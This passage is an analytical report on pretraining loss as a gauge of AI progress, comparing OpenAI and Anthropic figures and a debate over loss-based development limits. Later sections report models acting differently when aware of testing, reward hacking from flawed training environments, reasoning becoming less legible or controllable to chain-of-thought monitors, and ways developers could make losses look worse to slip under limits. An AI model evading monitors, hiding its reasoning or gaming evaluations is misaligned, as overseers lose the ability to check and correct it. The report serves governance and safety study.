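thezvi accepts this account but doubts that it shows lower loss caused the jump, since everything about the models tends to improve over time. To isolate the cause, OpenAI would have to give the same post-training to two base models with different losses.

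The thresholds in the table were also identified in hindsight. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody could predict which abilities would appear at which loss. His forecast for a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 doesn't name an ability, which makes it hard to prove wrong.

He concedes that companies' figures are hard to compare, that loss does not capture advances such as step-by-step reasoning, that nobody knows how low it can go, and that it does not correspond directly to any task people care about.

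### What the unknown floor does to these figures

Because k is inversely proportional to the excess loss, going from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 multiplies k by

(0.91 − floor) ÷ (0.76 − floor)

The table gives this multiple for three possible floors, along with the multiples for OpenAI's unreleased model and for a future model at 0.70.

| Floor | k at 0.76, relative to GPT-4 | k at 0.732 | k at 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
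| 0.4 | 1.4 times | 1.5 times | 1.7 times |
| 0.6 | 1.9 times | 2.3 times | 3.1 times |
| 0.7 | 3.5 times | 6.6 times | no limit |

OpenAI's losses rule out a floor above 0.732, barring sampling error, but they don't show which row is right. Pachocki expects models to reach 0.68, which implies that he thinks the floor is no higher than that.

How much k grew with the latest progress also depends on the floor. As the loss fell from 0.76 to 0.732, k grew by 8% if the floor is 0.4, but nearly doubled if it is 0.7.

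Even a multiple of 3.5 seems small compared with the difference between GPT-4 and a model that solves open problems in mathematics. Unless the floor is very close to 0.76, most of that difference probably comes from things k does not capture, such as reinforcement learning or better accuracy at a few decisive tokens.

### Comparing one company with another

Microsoft reports a loss of 0.819 for MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's test set, so the figure is directly comparable with OpenAI's. Suleyman puts the model in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. It is clearly behind GPT-6.2 Astra, but the size of the gap depends on the assumed floor. Astra's k would be 1.2 times MAI-2's with a floor of 0.4, 1.4 times with a floor of 0.6, and 2.0 times with a floor of 0.7.

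This comparison may favour OpenAI because the test consists of OpenAI's code, and OpenAI's models may have trained on more text that resembles it. MAI-2 could therefore be a better general predictor than 0.819 suggests.

Suleyman calls Microsoft's access to the test set a special case and says that comparisons across the industry will need other test sets, and perhaps bits per byte. Researchers can already compare open models without the companies' help. In *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, Taylor and McCoy corrected for differences between tokenizers and found that Meta's Llama Scout did substantially worse than models that use far fewer parameters per token. But their method requires a model's token probabilities, which companies seldom provide in full for their best models.

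*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic measures loss on its own code and in its own units, so only the shape of its curve, not the values, can be compared with OpenAI's. 机器之心 takes its loss figures from Kaplan's chart.

| Date | Model | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Claude 1 | 0.313 |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 0.295 |
| June 2024 to February 2025 | Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 |
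| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | 0.250 |
| June 2026 | Fable 5 | 0.250 |
| September 2026 | Opus 5.5 | 0.243 |
| Autumn 2026 | Fable 5.2 | 0.237 |
| November 2026 | Unreleased model | 0.225 |

oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) puts it more narrowly and describes the slopes as comparable. But slopes depend on the units too, since a loss per byte falls by less than the same loss per token. Percentages avoid this problem. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Fable 5.2, Anthropic's loss fell by 15%. Between o3, which came out two months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's fell by 16%. The unreleased November models bring both falls to 19%. The match could be a coincidence, because the two sets of code probably have different floors, but these figures give no reason to think that either company's pretraining improved much more than the other's.

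### Why OpenAI's loss fell faster in 2026

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for METR. They fitted two joined straight lines to the losses, leaving out the unreleased model. The loss fell by 0.022 nats a year until February 2026, then 7.1 times as fast, by 0.156 nats a year. 机器之心 reports METR's range for this multiple as about 4 to 10.

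The acceleration is surprising because, under a scaling law, each doubling of computation lowers the loss by less than the previous one. If the new rate continued from 0.732, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in two and a half months and 0.68 in four months. That would put Pachocki's next window in early 2027.

Two straight lines do not show every change in pace. The loss fell by 0.08 in at most a year between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then by only about 0.01 over the next two years, between GPT-4 and o3. GPT-4.5, a larger model, reached 0.876 in February 2025, and thezvi notes that GPT-5.5 was at a similar level in 2026. OpenAI's pretraining therefore improved quickly, nearly stalled, and then improved quickly again. The recent pace looks much less extraordinary when compared with the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 instead of the stall.

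In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that delayed work could produce this pattern. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. According to gw, OpenAI had also failed to scale up its pretraining during those two years, leaving it with spare computing power. Once it solved its pretraining problems, it could apply the accumulated research and enlarge its training runs at the same time. Outsiders estimate that the largest runs take three or four months, which fits the five or six months that gw puts between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra. gw does not claim that this definitely happened, but criticises METR for leaving it out of the analysis.

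Pachocki similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computation, and less to automation, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

Automation may matter more at Anthropic. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR studied Anthropic separately and estimated that its models' capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) adds that about 80% of the acceleration could be due to using AI in research and development. But this estimate concerns capabilities, and the loss could have changed differently.

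Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but its rate of decline increased much less than OpenAI's. The loss fell by about 0.018 a year between Claude 1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and by about 0.043 a year, or about two and a half times as fast, between Mythos Preview and the unreleased November model. If automation had sped up pretraining about equally at both companies, we would expect a larger increase at Anthropic. The comparison rests on a handful of models of different sizes, but it favours an explanation specific to OpenAI.

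Later models should help settle which explanation is right. Under gw's explanation, the decline should slow again once the backlog of research runs out. If automation is the main cause, the decline should continue or get faster.

A change of tokenizer could also have distorted the curve. If the tokenizer that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o needs 5% fewer tokens for the same code, an equally good model would have a loss per token about 5% higher, and GPT-4o's 0.904 would correspond to 0.859 in GPT-4's tokens. Part of the stall after GPT-4 in the uncorrected curve would then be due to the tokenizer, and the acceleration in 2026 would be smaller than it looks. The change cannot explain the most recent fall, however. Willison describes an experiment in which models from the GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 families all reported the same token count, which suggests that they share a tokenizer.

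The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact; thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small. Random error is unlikely to explain the shape, because every model predicts the same text. If the difference between two models' losses varied from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, 10,000 independent tokens would be enough to measure the average difference to within about 0.005 nats.

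Bias is a more plausible problem. If OpenAI trained its recent models on more code that resembles its own, their loss would have fallen faster on this test set than on other text. OpenAI could check this by publishing the same models' losses on general text. Pachocki expects those losses to be informative as well.

### Higher scores at the same loss

Kaplan compared losses with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

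| Model | Loss (each company's own measure) | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 and o3 to reason before answering. It did not do this with GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. The three Claude models gained more than 10 points at the same loss.

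The same figures also contain evidence for loss as a measure of performance. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 used this kind of reasoning, and GPT-4.5, whose loss was 0.028 lower, scored 10 points higher. Better pretraining seems to have helped, but training models to reason helped about twice as much.

Among the 2026 Claude models for which 机器之心 gives both a loss and a score, models with lower loss scored higher, with one exception. Fable 5 had a loss of 0.250 and scored 169.9, Fable 5.2 had 0.237 and scored 179.4, and the unreleased November model had 0.225 and scored 186.3. The exception is an unreleased model from August, which had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scored 1.6 points less. We cannot attribute the whole gain to pretraining, because Anthropic was also improving its post-training during those months. For example, Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points more than Fable 5 with a loss only 0.002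 lower.

The size of these gains depends on how Anthropic built the index. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* compares the Epoch index to IQ because modelling assumptions determine the index's intervals. Ten points low on the scale may therefore not represent the same improvement as ten points higher up. Anthropic also tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public ones, which makes comparisons between the companies less reliable. Neither problem changes the order of o3 and GPT-4.5, which are both OpenAI models.

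Reinforcement learning may also explain when each company's scores began to rise faster. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), finds that each company's scores on the public index accelerated only once, to about twice their earlier rate. OpenAI's did so in 2024, around the introduction of reasoning models, and Anthropic's in late 2025. nostalgebraist therefore asks whether the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic is a later instance of the same reinforcement learning effect rather than a result of automated research.

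Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* offers some evidence that reinforcement learning contributed to the acceleration. Progress sped up on other measures but not on an index based on WeirdML V2, a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning had not focused on such conditions. But developers also began using more computation per answer around the same time, so Epoch AI cannot attribute the acceleration to reinforcement learning alone.

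In 2026, the cross-entropy loss of OpenAI's models fell much faster than before, but METR found no equally large acceleration in scores on the Epoch index. This was the opposite of the earlier mismatch, so a fixed formula for converting loss into capability would have failed in both periods.

### Limits based on loss

Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. No developer would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a specified milestone. One milestone could be developing a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which looks for misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. He expects models with a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 to be harder to audit for alignment and more likely to notice when they are being tested.

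Kaplan shares the aim of preventing AI from improving itself without human oversight. He calls loss an excellent research tool, since researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and he would keep it as an early warning. But he has three objections to basing a limit on it.

His first objection is that loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning. A limit of 0.88 on OpenAI's scale would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) had raised a similar problem with laws that assume more advanced AI comes from larger pretraining runs.

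This is a strong objection to a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki proposed using other measurements as well. Stopping GPT-4.5 first could also make sense if the aim is to limit what developers can build from a base model. GPT-4.5 might have surpassed o3 if OpenAI had given it the same reasoning training. OpenAI hasn't published such a model, so Kaplan's figures aren't enough to tell whether a limit on loss would have stopped the wrong model.

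Kaplan also argues that a limit would encourage developers to make their losses look worse. According to 机器之心, he lists several ways to do this without weakening the finished model. A developer could change how the learning rate declines at the end of pretraining, add other training objectives, or test the model on text in an unfamiliar format. Customers do not pay for a low pretraining loss, so a worse figure does the developer almost no harm. Lowering a score on finished capabilities is harder, because the developer has to release a worse product or lie about the results.

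Outside evaluators with access to the training run could catch some of these methods, and both companies have committed to hosting such evaluators. But the evaluators would need to know what the loss would have been under ordinary training, which is difficult when training methods change from one model to the next.

Kaplan also objects that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller base models, which he considers more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, which are tasks with automatic rewards. A badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue a high score by unwanted means. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports Anthropic's evidence that flawed environments contributed to some of its recent incidents.

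He supports this with automated audits of four models that went through post-training together. A lower score means less misaligned behaviour.

| Model, from smallest to largest | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The larger models did better, but Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, and may have behaved better for that reason. The comparison doesn't test his claim directly, because it varies the base model while keeping post-training similar. A direct test would compare a small base model given heavy reinforcement learning with a large one given less, both trained to the same level of capability.

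Kaplan acknowledges that lower loss could make models harder to monitor. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. It also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat less legible. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked to. Kaplan replies that the models used as monitors can improve along with pretraining, and IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that he expects them to help catch specific misconduct such as tampering with evaluations. It is still uncertain whether monitors will improve fast enough to make up for having less reasoning to read.

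He proposes tracking general capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, alongside loss. He also suggests a waiting period between training a new frontier model and using it for research on AI capabilities, to give evaluators time to take the measurements that are possible only after training.
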